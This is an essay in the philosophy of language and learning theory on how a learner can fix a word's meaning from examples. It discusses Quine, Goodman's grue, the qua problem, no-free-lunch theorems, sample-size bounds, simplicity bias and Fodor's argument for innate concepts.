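Quine's explanation is not empty, even though he infers the spacing from the same learning it is meant to explain, because distances worked out from one set of colours predict what the child will do with others. The philosopher Donald Davidson worried that the tests might create the spacing they seem to reveal. Quine replies that psychologists could dismiss this worry if children tested in different orders gave much the same results. He notes that the method could then find only the parts of the spacing that children share.

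The spacing also suggests how a learner fills in *D*, the degree of similarity that the word requires. In Quine's account, "red" has no sharp boundary at first. The child is most likely to apply it to the reddest things and less likely to as the hue moves away from them, while differences in shape and brightness hardly matter. She will also call a doubtful shade red more readily when it is next to green.

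Quine then notices that a single scale of distance can't fit how a child learns both "ball" and "red". When she learns "ball", a red, a yellow and a green ball seem closer to one another for her than any of them is to a red kerchief. When she learns "red", the red ball seems closer to the kerchief than to the green ball. He concludes that a simple notion of distance may have to give way to distances in various "respects", and says there is no reason to speculate further.

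But the spacing was supposed to supply the respect in which the examples are similar. The child still has to choose between colour and shape, although she is much better off than a learner who could treat any feature as relevant. If she starts with a short list, such as colour, shape, size and texture, she can eliminate the irrelevant ones in the way Kotarbińska described. This works if the teacher's meaning is on the list and the list is short enough for a few examples to leave one candidate. The second condition is a matter for theorems about generalisation.

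### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a word that shows how much depends on the list. In a common version of his definition, with *t* standing for some future time:

A thing is *grue* if and only if it is green and someone examines it before time *t*, or it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*.

Let *t* be the first moment of 2050. This afternoon, a teacher shows a learner an emerald, a lime and a blade of grass, and says "green" each time. All three are green, and because they are being examined before 2050, they are also grue. She then holds up a blue plate and says "not green". The plate is not grue either, because it is blue and has been examined before 2050. Every example she could give before 2050 would fit both words equally well.

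In 2050 a miner digs up an emerald and a sapphire that nobody has seen before. A learner who took the teacher's word to mean "green" will apply it to the emerald, while one who took it to mean "grue" will apply it to the sapphire. Nothing has to change colour for the learners to differ, and the lime, if it is still green, is also still grue.

Goodman argued that a learner cannot dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if someone examines it before *t*, and otherwise bleen". Which pair of words looks simple depends on which pair one starts with, so a learner would already need "green", or something that works like it, to rule out "grue" for its complexity.

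On Quine's view, the learner relies on her innate spacing of qualities, meaning her inborn sense of how alike things are. An emerald she sees in 2026 and a new one she sees in 2050 look alike to her, whereas an emerald and a sapphire do not. She never considers "grue", so she needs no reason to reject it. This seems to be the right account of how people in fact learn colour words, because human eyes react to the light a thing reflects and not to whether anyone has examined it before.

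A sceptic could ask how Quine knows that the child's spacing will not change in 2050. All her behaviour so far is consistent with such a change, as with Kripke's pupil. The structure of her eyes makes a change very unlikely, but that judgement relies on past observations of eyes. Quine's spacing can explain why people call the new emerald "green", but it does not show that they would be right.

### Goodman against similarity

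Goodman (1970) also attacked the notion of similarity that Quine relies on. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, he asks which bags at an airport are most alike. A bystander may go by shape, size and colour. The pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about where the bags are going and whose they are. The question of which bags are *really* most alike has no answer until someone specifies the respect in which to compare them. Any two things are alike in countless ways if every way of grouping things counts as a similarity.

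Goodman thinks that once someone names the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that two bags are similar in being red is only to say that both are red. If he is right, Kotarbińska's formula becomes trivial once the hearer fills in *R* and *D*, which contain all the information the learner lacks. "A thing is red if it resembles the tomato in colour, closely enough" then means little more than "a thing is red if it is red".

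This is a strong objection to anyone who explains a general term by saying that the things it applies to are similar. It is a weaker objection to Quine, who also thought that similarity is hard to define in logical terms. His claim is about how certain creatures respond to things, rather than about a relation between the things. Someone can describe how pigeons react to colours without holding that colour is the respect in which things are really alike. But the airport example suggests that one person's comparisons vary with what she is trying to do. She may sort bags by colour when she is looking for her own and by weight when she has to lift them. A fixed innate spacing can't explain both, so her activity must help determine the respect in which she compares them, as the builder's work does when his assistant learns "slab".

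Quine still had to explain why the innate spacing serves people so well, and in *Natural Kinds* he appeals to evolution. Suppose that two animals become ill after eating a red berry on a Tuesday. One avoids red berries from then on, while the other avoids berries it finds on Tuesdays. The animal that groups by colour is more likely to survive and, if its way of grouping is hereditary, to pass it on. After many generations, most animals of that species will group things in ways that help them predict what will happen.

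Natural selection cannot explain why our innate sense of similarity would follow "green" rather than "grue". Before *t*, animals that group green things together and animals that group grue things together would behave identically, so selection could not have favoured either. Expecting a grouping that worked in the past to keep working is itself an induction, and Quine did not offer evolution as a proof that induction is reliable. Selection also favours groupings that are useful to an animal over those that are important in nature. Colour is conspicuous to people, who have long had to find fruit among leaves, but it matters little in physics.

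These limits matter less for learning words, because the child only needs to divide the world as her teacher does. If they share an innate sense of similarity, it can make them agree even if they are both wrong. It helps much less with words like "carburettor" or "mortgage", where it gives no hint of what the word covers.

Quine thought that people outgrow their innate standards of similarity as they learn science, and come to group whales with cows instead of fish. A blog post, *Evolution quotes Quine on evolving similarity*, quotes his description of this later kind of similarity, by which things are alike so far as they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". This description leaves open what a word such as "water" applied to before the science existed.

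### Kripke and Putnam: samples with a hidden nature

According to the description theory, which was dominant until about 1970, "tiger" applies to whatever fits a description speakers associate with it, such as "large striped carnivorous cat". *Reference* (Devitt, 1998) reviews the arguments Kripke and Putnam made against this view. A tiger without stripes would still be a tiger. Many people who talk about elms and beeches can't describe any difference between them, and many can't tell gold from fool's gold. When people thought whales were fish, they were still referring to whales.

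Putnam's best-known argument is about Twin Earth, an imaginary planet almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts about what they called "water". But Oscar was referring to H2O and his double to XYZ. If Putnam is right, what they were referring to depended on something outside their heads.

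Kripke and Putnam replaced descriptions with an account in which someone first fixes what a word applies to by using it for some samples. "Gold" then applies to everything with the same internal structure as those samples, which turned out to be atoms with 79 protons. People who pick up the word in conversation can talk about gold without having seen the samples or being able to recognise the metal, because a chain of speakers connects them to people who saw the samples. Philosophers call this a causal theory because the samples and the earlier speakers are among the causes of what later speakers say.

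Appealing to natural kinds is an attractive answer to the bootstrap problem. Devitt points out that description theories only "pass the referential buck" to other words, and the chain of words has to end somewhere. It seems that it could end with samples that share a hidden nature. *R* would be "has the same inner structure as these", and the samples would have that structure whether or not the learner could think about it.

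But the causal theory gives the word a correct application without telling the learner which things the word applies to. Oscar's word "water" may apply to H2O and not to XYZ, even though he can't tell them apart. To sort new samples, a learner still needs something like Quine's innate spacing of qualities, which leads her to try clear, tasteless liquids and not blue ones. The causal theory explains at most how her sorting could be wrong. It also fits "water" much better than "red" or "pencil", because neither red things nor pencils share an internal structure.

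### Horse, mammal, pet

Even where the samples share a nature, they share more than one. Suppose someone introduces the word "horse" by pointing to a few horses. Those animals are also mammals and vertebrates, and some may be pets or investments. Devitt asks what makes the word apply to all and only horses, when the same animals could have been used just as well to introduce a word for mammals. This is called the *qua problem*, from the Latin word for "as", because the question is why the speaker names the animals as horses and not as mammals.

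Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, describes a version of the qua problem for names. Michael Devitt's favourite example is his cat Nana. Whoever named her saw her only briefly, and perhaps saw only her head as she looked around a corner. Something must explain why "Nana" names the whole cat for her whole life, instead of her head or the stage of her that existed that afternoon. These alternatives match Quine's rabbit parts and rabbit stages, and they are a problem for people who wanted facts about the world to determine which one a term refers to.

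More samples rule out some of the alternative meanings. Once somebody applies the word to a wild horse, it can't mean "pet". But every horse is a mammal, so no number of horses will exclude "mammal". Pointing to a cow and shaking one's head would exclude it. On the causal theory, as Devitt describes it, people fix a word's reference by applying it to samples of the kind, but the theory does not explain what part the rejected cases play.

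### Bringing a concept back in

Devitt and Kim Sterelny proposed a repair in their textbook *Language and Reality*. They suggest that a person who introduces a word must, at some level, think of the thing in front of her under a broad category such as "animal" or "material object". The category and the causal link together identify the thing, so their theory is partly descriptive and partly causal. If she thinks of the thing as an animal and there is no animal there, she has not named anything. They require this only of people who introduce a word, so someone who picks it up later can have the category wrong, as people did when they thought whales were fish.

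This concession matters little for a theory of reference, but it matters a lot for explaining first words, because the person who names the horse now needs the concept of an animal, and the bootstrap problem starts again with that concept. The category also seems too broad. It may explain why "Nana" does not name an afternoon's portion of a cat, but it does not distinguish thinking of a horse as a horse from thinking of it as a mammal, since it is an animal either way. Devitt and Sterelny could ask for a narrower category, such as "species of animal", but a learner is even less likely to have that concept before her first words.

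Jutronić reports that they felt torn between the two kinds of explanation, and that Devitt later wondered whether the problem was more one for psychology than for philosophy.

Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, tries to defend the descriptive element against Kripke's sceptic. Martin Kusch pointed out that a sceptic can reinterpret whatever the person giving the name has in mind. If she thinks "I name this individual Kripke", the sceptic may suggest that by "individual" she means something that is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam afterwards, a reinterpretation of the same kind as "grue". Douglas replies that a word's causal history determines which uses of it other speakers accept and which they reject. They would not accept this use of "individual", so the sceptic cannot appeal to it.

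Jutronić objects that past uses of a word can't explain how its first use acquired a meaning. That seems correct for the first speakers of a language. A child is in a better position, because the adults around her already use the word and will correct her. But Douglas assumes that the person giving the name has "individual" or some similar word to think with, and a child learning her first word has no such word.

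### Trying to do without the concept

Several philosophers have looked for a more selective causal link. In 1983, Sterelny suggested that a person could name a kind if she had acquired a reliable ability to recognise its members, which need not involve any description, and had in mind some of its causal powers, such as a cat's power to catch mice. Richard Miller objected in 1992 that a person who can recognise kangaroos can thereby also recognise hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and sources of food, so her ability does not favour any one of these classes over the others.

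Miller himself proposes that the word refers to the kind that was responsible for her ability. He thinks one can identify this kind by asking whether seeing a different animal, such as a koala, would have given her the same ability. If a koala would have done so, she gained an ability to recognise marsupials, and her word applies to them. If only a kangaroo would have done so, her word applies to kangaroos.

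Jutronić objects that the person is looking at a kangaroo and a marsupial at the same time, and that Miller has not explained why one disposition should prevail over the other. Miller says it is a brute fact that children learn to react differently to dogs and cats. Such facts may determine what a word applies to, but which ability someone gains from seeing a kangaroo depends on what else looks like a kangaroo to her. A creature that saw little difference between kangaroos and koalas would acquire the ability to recognise both. In the causal theory, the world was supposed to determine *R*, but in Miller's version *R* also depends on something very like Quine's spacing.

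Other proposals try to explain how the brain provides that help. Penelope Maddy suggested in 1984 that repeated sightings of triangles build up groups of neurons, first for the corners and later for the whole figure. Whether a person names the triangle or one of its corners would then depend on which group is active. In Dan Ryder's 2004 theory, cells in the cerebral cortex become tuned to features that occur together. Manes, hooves and neighing occur together in horses, while animals in general share a looser set of features, including the ability to move by themselves. Ryder argues that there is normally a fact about which set of features shaped a given cell, and that this fact determines whether the cell stands for horses or for animals.

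According to Jutronić, Kusch criticized Maddy for not explaining how events in the brain relate to mental states. This gap is not serious for the bootstrap problem, because a learner needs only some state that makes her treat the next horse like the last one. Maddy and Ryder add to Quine the idea that experience could build much of that state without words. But both accounts depend on particular theories of how neurons learn, and Ryder's cells must already respond to some features before they can detect which ones occur together.

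Jutronić puts most hope in *teleosemantics*, the view that a mental state represents whatever it has the biological function of representing. Sterelny argued in 1990 that colour vision has the function of tracking surface colours, which stay fairly constant when the light changes. A child's first concept of red could therefore be about a surface colour, even though particular wavelengths and intensities of light caused it. He and Devitt later suggested that "rabbit" is grounded in rabbits because the grounding involves a perceptual state with the function of representing rabbits.

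Karen Neander developed the most detailed theory of this kind in 2017. She thinks that when a fly passes in front of a frog, the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, rather than a fly or food. Her reason is that the system evolved to respond to those features. If she is right, a frog has a definite *R* without having any words.

Neander restricts her theory to simple perceptual states, and calls the task of getting from these to human thought the "ramping-up problem". She suggests, among other things, that people form some everyday categories by averaging the shapes of their members, which would work better for cows and carrots than for mammals. P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher wrote in 2000 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that any basic terms escape the qua problem. Jutronić thinks that Neander has since given good reason for optimism. Neander's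 theory makes it believable that evolution settled what some perceptual states are about, but it does not yet explain how a child who sees a horse acquires a word for horses rather than for mammals.

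## How many concepts fit a set of labelled examples

A child who hears "horse" while looking at a horse could think it means horses, mammals or pets. We can count the meanings that a set of examples leaves open only after fixing what the learner can notice. Suppose she notices only whether a thing is red, whether it is round and whether it is shiny. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, a ripe tomato is 111, and a polished red bus, which isn't round, is 101.

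Three yes-or-no attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. The learner can't tell apart two objects of the same kind, so for her the meaning of a word is just a yes or a no for each of the eight kinds. Computer scientists call each way of giving these answers a *concept*. They mean less by the word than philosophers do, since any way of sorting the kinds counts, whether or not anyone has thought of it. There are 2^8 = 256 such concepts. In general, *n* attributes give 2^n kinds of object and 2^(2^n) concepts. With five attributes there are more than four billion concepts, and with ten the number of concepts has 309 digits.

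A labelled example settles whether the concept applies to one kind of object and leaves the other kinds open. After examples of *m* of the 2^n kinds, 2^(2^n − m) concepts still fit. For any kind the learner hasn't seen, these concepts form pairs that differ only on that kind, so exactly half of them apply to it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, for any number of possible labels, an equal share of the remaining concepts gives each label to an unseen kind.

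### Four examples

A teacher shows the learner four things and tells her whether a new word applies to them:

| Object | Red | Round | Shiny | Does the word apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Bus | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Green apple | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ball of red wool | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Four of the eight kinds have no label yet, so 2^(8 − 4) = 16 concepts fit. The learner then sees a brick, which is red but neither round nor shiny. Eight of the 16 concepts apply to it. If the teacher labels the brick, eight concepts remain, but half of them apply to the next unlabelled kind. The same is true for each kind up to the last, so the learner never has a reason to guess one way or the other.

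Now suppose she considers only conjunctions, such as "red and not round". A conjunction can require an attribute, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, including the one that ignores everything and applies to all objects. The tomato is round and the bus is not, so the conjunction she is looking for must ignore roundness. It must require redness, or it would apply to the apple, and shininess, or it would apply to the wool. Only "red and shiny" is left, and it does not apply to the brick. If the teacher had accepted the wool, only "red" would have been left.

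Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, concluded that any learner without a bias can only repeat the labels its teacher gave it. Considering only conjunctions is one bias. Another is to allow all 256 concepts but try the conjunctions first, and turn to the others only when no conjunction fits.

A learner who considers only conjunctions will never learn a word for any of the 229 concepts, out of 256, that are not conjunctions, such as "red or shiny", however many examples she sees. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, regarded this as a fundamental difficulty with programs that describe concepts in a fixed language. They proposed that a program should extend its own language, using several sources of knowledge to decide which extensions were plausible.

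### The ugly duckling

The Japanese physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every concept counts as a property that things can share, any two different things have as many properties in common as any other two. The learner therefore can't use overall similarity in place of a list of permitted concepts. By that measure, the brick has as much in common with the apple and the wool as with the tomato and the bus.

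A concept that applies to both the tomato and the bus may or may not apply to each of the other six kinds, so there are 2^6 = 64 such concepts. The same calculation gives 64 for the tomato and a green cardboard box, which is not red, round or shiny. Watanabe called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling because, by this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

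In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson notes that this puzzle arises even with eight kinds of object, so it doesn't depend on infinity. Philosophers usually discuss it for an infinite number of properties. He prefers to keep the idea that things resemble one another by sharing properties, and to give more weight to properties that are more natural or important.

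Counting only the conjunctions is a crude way to do this. The tomato and the bus share four of them: "red", "shiny", "red and shiny", and the one that applies to everything. The tomato and the cardboard box share only the last. This breaks the tie only because someone has decided which properties to count. Quine's innate spacing of qualities would also break it, since a creature with such a spacing in effect gives some shared properties more weight than others.

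### No free lunch

Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but it leaves open whether one bias is best whatever the word means. The American physicist David Wolpert ruled out such a bias, in a particular sense, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He compared learning methods by the mistakes they make on objects outside the training examples. The concept that the learner is supposed to arrive at is called the target. Wolpert found that, loosely speaking, for any two methods, each does better than the other on equally many possible targets. If all targets are equally likely, every method therefore has the same expected error on new objects. Such results are called "no-free-lunch theorems".

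The four examples left 16 possible targets. A learner who settles on "red and shiny" will answer "no" for each of the four unseen kinds. She gets all four right for one of the 16 targets, three right for four of them, two right for six, one right for four, and none right for the last. On average she gets two right, the same as someone who always answers "yes" or someone who tosses a coin.

Wolpert's result also covers methods for choosing between methods. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some of the labelled examples, trains several programs on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the held-back examples. A second researcher could pick the one that does worst. Wolpert's theorem implies that, over all targets, the second researcher does better as often as the first.

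The assumption that all targets are equally likely is strong because it makes the labels behave like tosses of a fair coin, so that four of them carry no information about the fifth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that making this assumption in effect assumes that learning is impossible. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says he used the assumption to compare methods and never recommended it as a belief about the world. He also points out that showing it to be false does not tell anyone which method to use.

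Both points seem right. If some targets are more common than others, a learner whose bias favours the common ones will do better than chance, and a learner with the opposite bias will do worse than chance. So a good bias has to suit the learner's world, and it is natural to suppose she got it from experience of that world.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner's first bias cannot come from experience. They treat each problem she has already solved as a single example, and the next problem as an unseen object. By the same counting argument, every possible next problem fits her past equally well.

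They also apply the argument to evolution. In a huge population where every possible way of responding to situations was equally common and a wrong response was fatal, the creatures that survived three days would do no better than chance on the fourth if it brought a new situation. Quine's appeal to evolution therefore works only if some ways of grouping things were more common than others from the start. This may well have been so, since Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the molecules from which life began could form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

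### How many examples are enough

If the learner already has a limited hypothesis class *H*, we can calculate a sufficient number of examples. Suppose that some concept in *H* always gives the correct label, and that her examples and later cases are drawn independently and at random from the same source. She picks any concept in *H* that fits all her examples. She wants it to be wrong about at most a fraction ε of later cases, and she accepts a probability δ of failing.

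Call a concept bad if it is wrong about more than ε of the cases. The probability that a bad concept fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, and the probability that it fits all *m* is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |*H*| bad concepts, where |*H*| is the number of concepts in the class. So the probability that any of them survives is at most |*H*| × e^(−εm). This is no greater than δ if

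*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

With ten attributes there are 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions, and 140 examples are enough when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For the class of all concepts, the formula gives 7,128 examples, although there are only 1,024 kinds of object. The learner may not need that many, since she could learn any concept by seeing one labelled example of each kind. But the counting argument shows that if she treats all concepts alike, she can find out whether a concept applies to a given kind only by seeing a labelled example of that kind.

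Because the formula contains the logarithm of |*H*|, a large class doesn't require many more examples than a small one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a related formula that allows some mistakes on the examples. They describe someone who tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and chooses the best. The chance is over 99 per cent that the chosen model's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

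The formula depends on how many concepts the class contains, not on which ones they are. It gives the same result for any class of 59,049 concepts that includes the correct one, whether or not they are conjunctions. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a learner has to find a rule that turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, using arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. She learns that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The obvious rule is that *x* gives *x*, so 0 gives 0. The rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits the examples, but under it 0 gives 9. Each rule belongs to a class of 361 similar rules, so the size of the class is no reason to prefer the obvious one.

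### Learning from positive examples alone

The teacher needed the apple and the wool to rule out concepts that were too broad. Examples of horses alone can never exclude "mammal" as the meaning of "horse", but they can make it improbable. The American cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum explained this with what he called the size principle. If the examples are drawn at random from the things the word applies to, each example that fits two meanings favours the narrower one, by a factor equal to how many times more things the broader one covers.

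Suppose a farm has 40 mammals, ten of which are horses. If the word means "horse", the probability that the teacher picks a particular horse is 1 in 10. If it means "mammal", the probability is 1 in 40. One example therefore favours "horse" by 4 to 1, and three examples favour it by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. A learner who at first found the two meanings equally likely should now be about 98 per cent sure that the word means "horse". Even if she had at first thought "mammal" ten times as likely, "horse" would now be favoured by 6.4 to 1. If the word meant "mammal", it would be a strange coincidence for the teacher to pick a horse all three times.

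If the teacher is standing in a stable and naming whatever is in front of him, it is no coincidence that all three examples are horses. They would be equally probable whether the word meant "horse" or "mammal", so the learner should not change her mind about which it means. Hearing the word in many different places would help, because the teacher would sooner or later apply it to a cow if it meant "mammal".

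The size principle also favours meanings that are too narrow. If the three examples were different horses, they favour "one of these three animals" over "horse" by about 37 to 1. The learner avoids this conclusion only if she thought such a meaning very improbable before seeing the examples. If she initially gave every possible set of animals the same probability, she would have no more reason to apply the word to a fourth horse than to a cow.

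### Simplicity as a bias

Perhaps the right bias is to prefer simple concepts. Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A list of a million labels that alternates between yes and no has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. Most possible lists of that length have no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. So when Wolpert averages over all targets, most of them have no such pattern.

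Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of several real datasets far more than anyone could compress random labels. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small picture, and trained a network designed for photographs to predict the labels. It did well, although neighbouring points in these pictures were unrelated. Even untrained language models produced simple, repetitive strings of ten symbols much more often than complicated ones. The researchers conclude that real problems and neural networks both tend towards simplicity, and that no-free-lunch theorems should not influence how people build models.

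This is persuasive as practical advice. An engineer with a table of airline delays needn't care how her program would do on labels with no pattern. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) similarly describes problems in science as rarely arbitrary. But a preference for simple concepts is itself an inductive bias, so its success is not a counterexample to the theorem.

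It is also hard to say why the preference works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept that theorems connect small classes of models with reliable generalisation, but know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model. A model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, as with "green" and "grue". They conclude that the choice of language is part of the bias.

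Ebtekar and colleagues respond to this problem by measuring simplicity relative to all the information the learner already has. This is a sensible way to describe a program that can consult the internet, but it makes what a learner finds simple depend on what she starts with, which is the subject of the bootstrap problem.

A bias towards simple rules can also mislead a learner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes networks as trading a rule's simplicity against how well it predicts the labels. With few examples, a network may learn a trivial shortcut that more examples would rule out. Some concepts, such as *parity*, are hard to approach through simpler ones. Parity applies when an odd number of certain attributes are present. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research in which transformers, the type of network behind most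 language models, were so strongly biased towards simple rules that they failed to learn from some noisy data of this general sort.

### Choosing the attributes

The choice of language matters even with eight kinds of object. Suppose a second learner has the attribute "matched" instead of "shiny", and "matched" applies to things that are both red and shiny and to things that are neither. She can tell apart the same eight kinds of object as the first learner, and 16 concepts still fit the teacher's four examples. But now two conjunctions fit them. One is "red and matched", which applies to the same things as "red and shiny". The other is "matched" alone, which also applies to the green cardboard box.

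"Matched" sounds contrived only to someone who starts with "shiny" as a basic attribute. Both learners see the same examples and prefer conjunctions, but they describe the examples using different attributes, and that difference alone leaves one of them unsure about the box.

The counting argument proves that examples alone never favour one answer over another for an unseen object. Any learner who does favour one has an inductive bias, and she will do better than chance only if that bias suits the concepts she has to learn. This does not show that the bias consists of general terms. A machine could have a sensor for each of the three attributes and a circuit that switches off each conjunction the examples rule out. It would arrive at "red and shiny" after the same four examples as a person who silently said "red", "round" and "shiny" to herself, and the same arithmetic applies to both. The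 American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anyone who tests a hypothesis must already have the concepts in it, but this is a claim about what testing a hypothesis involves and needs a different kind of argument.

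## Whether a learner must already have every concept it tests

The machine was built with sensors for "red", "round" and "shiny", so it only had to learn from examples how to combine them. According to an older theory, examples can supply the basic concepts too. On this theory, a person acquires the concept of red by looking at a tomato, a bus and a postbox, attending to what they have in common and ignoring the rest. The British philosopher Peter Geach called this theory *abstractionism* and attacked it in *Mental Acts* (1957).

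### Attending to what examples share

Geach regards a concept as an ability to make judgements of a certain kind, which people show mainly by using words intelligently. He denies that anyone gains such an ability by abstraction. The theory has difficulty explaining "or" and "not", since a scene contains no *or* for attention to single out. Some abstractionists replied that "or" comes from a feeling that goes with the word, such as hesitation, but a waiter who says that breakfast comes with tea or coffee is not hesitating. An abstractionist would also expect children to learn numbers by starting from groups of things, but children recite the numerals before they count things with them.

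Geach thinks abstractionism fails even for colours, which ought to suit it best. A red tomato is also coloured, in the sense that excludes black, white and grey. Abstractionism requires a learner to get "red" by attending to one feature of the tomato and "coloured" by attending to another, but the tomato is coloured because it is red, so there is no second feature to attend to. And if one feature can yield two concepts, attending to it doesn't explain why a learner acquires one and not the other. This is the qua problem again, applied to a quality instead of a horse. Geach concludes that the mind makes its concepts rather than finding them in experience.

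In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argues that anyone who can notice a sort of thing already has the concept of it, so the noticing can't explain how they got the concept. If a child connects "red" with red things because she notices that they are alike, she is already aware of resemblance, which is itself something general. Sellars thinks that Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed about how people form general ideas such as colour, but all assumed that merely having a sensation of crimson makes a person aware of crimson as a sort of thing. He calls this assumption part of the "Myth of the Given". He holds that all awareness of sorts is "a linguistic affair", and warns against picturing a child as if she were an adult in a strange forest at night, dimly aware of things and kinds and lacking only the labels.

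The abstractionists assumed that a learner can attend to a feature before having a concept of it. Sellars assumes that any attention that could explain how the learner gets the concept would already classify the feature. But a weaker kind of attention does not require classification. *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* distinguishes an observer who classifies something as red from an organism or device that merely responds differently to different things, as anything that avoids obstacles must. Sellars does not deny that sensations of red help cause a child to say "red". Her eyes and brain could therefore give colour more weight than shape without her noticing that anything is red, which is all that Quine's innate spacing requires.

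Sellars also needs this weaker kind of response, because his own view risks a regress. He thinks Jones can know by looking that a thing is green only if Jones also knows that his saying "green" is a reliable sign of green things, and knowing that seems to require earlier observations. Sellars replies that Jones began with a habit of saying "green" when he saw green things, which did not yet give him knowledge. Once Jones has more language, he can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that his saying "green" is reliable.

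### Fodor's argument

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner system of representation, rather like a language, and asked how anyone could add a concept to it. Imagine an experiment in which a learner sees cards with coloured shapes on them, and the experimenter tells her which ones are "flurg". She eventually works out that the flurg cards are the ones that are green or triangular. Applied to her, Fodor's argument runs like this:

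1. To learn a concept from examples is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and confirm one of them.
2. A learner can confirm a hypothesis only if she can represent it in thought.
3. The correct hypothesis is that flurg things are the green or triangular ones, and to represent it she must use the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, which is the very concept she is supposed to be learning.
4. So she had the concept before she confirmed the hypothesis.
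5. Nobody can learn a concept that they already have, so she did not learn this one.

She did learn that "flurg" expresses it. Fodor calls this "belief fixation", and thinks psychologists have mistaken it for concept learning. Evidence can make hypotheses on a learner's list more or less probable, but it doesn't add new ones. *Nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, connects this with the problem of "grue". A theory of induction has to start from predicates that the learner is ready to extend to new cases, so it cannot also explain where she got them.

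Fodor thought a person could get a concept without testing hypotheses. Someone might wake up with a new concept after brain surgery or a blow to the head. He refused to call this learning, because neither gives the person a reason to have that concept instead of another.

The steps above support a weak conclusion and, with an extra premise, a much stronger one. *Fodor on Concepts and Language* (Amini 2023) states the weak conclusion as the claim that nobody can learn a language that expresses more than the language they already know. A learner's means of expression must therefore be innate, but they could consist of a few basic concepts and some ways of combining them. The strong conclusion is that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is innate, including CARBURETTOR.

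Fodor argued for the strong conclusion in 1981 by adding that hardly any word-sized concepts are combinations of others. Cain's *50,000 Innate Concepts* gives BACHELOR as an exception, since a learner could build it from UNMARRIED and MAN. But most attempts at such definitions fail. "To paint a surface" does not mean "to cover it with paint", because an explosion in a paint factory can cover a wall with paint without painting it. Combining typical examples also fails, because a typical brown cow is not a mixture of a typical brown thing and a typical cow. Fodor inferred that most of these concepts have no parts. If so, experience can only trigger them, as a blow might. He ended the paper by admitting, "I am not convinced myself."

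In 2008 Fodor dropped the premise about definitions and argued that nobody can learn even a combined concept. Anyone who can think of something as green or triangular, he said, already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. He still wanted experience to play some part in how people get their concepts, so he suggested that a learner first forms a stereotype from examples, and her brain then fixes on a property that fits the stereotype. He counted only the first step as learning. On this proposal, a child could get the concept of a dog by seeing dogs, so whether the second step counts as learning matters to Fodor's theory but makes little difference to a parent teaching the word by pointing.

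### Building "or" from "not" and "and"

The learner who considered only conjunctions could think "not red and not shiny", but could not think "red or shiny". Suppose she can now also put "not" in front of a whole conjunction. She can then form "not (not red and not shiny)", which rules out only things that are neither red nor shiny. Like "red or shiny", it applies to the tomato, the ball of red wool and the green apple, but not to the green cardboard box. If she can use "not" and "and" as often as she likes, she can express all 256 concepts.

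So the learner had the means to express "red or shiny" in advance. But until she combines the parts, she can't remember the concept, reason with it, or connect it with a word, so it seems wrong to say that she already had it. Fodor himself allowed in 1981 that a combination might at first be available only as a hypothesis to test, and that the learner acquires the concept when confirming the hypothesis makes it available to the rest of her thinking.

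Fodor's later argument depends on when the learner acquires the concept. When she considers whether the flurg things are the ones that are green or triangular, she is already using the concept. So she had it before she confirmed the hypothesis, but she may not have had it before she formed the hypothesis. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) reply to Fodor's 2008 argument and suggest, among other things, that forming a revised concept can itself be the learning. Deigan (2022) makes a related point about learners that generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner may hit on a hypothesis once and be unable to find it again until she labels it, so being able to reach it by luck is not the same as possessing it.

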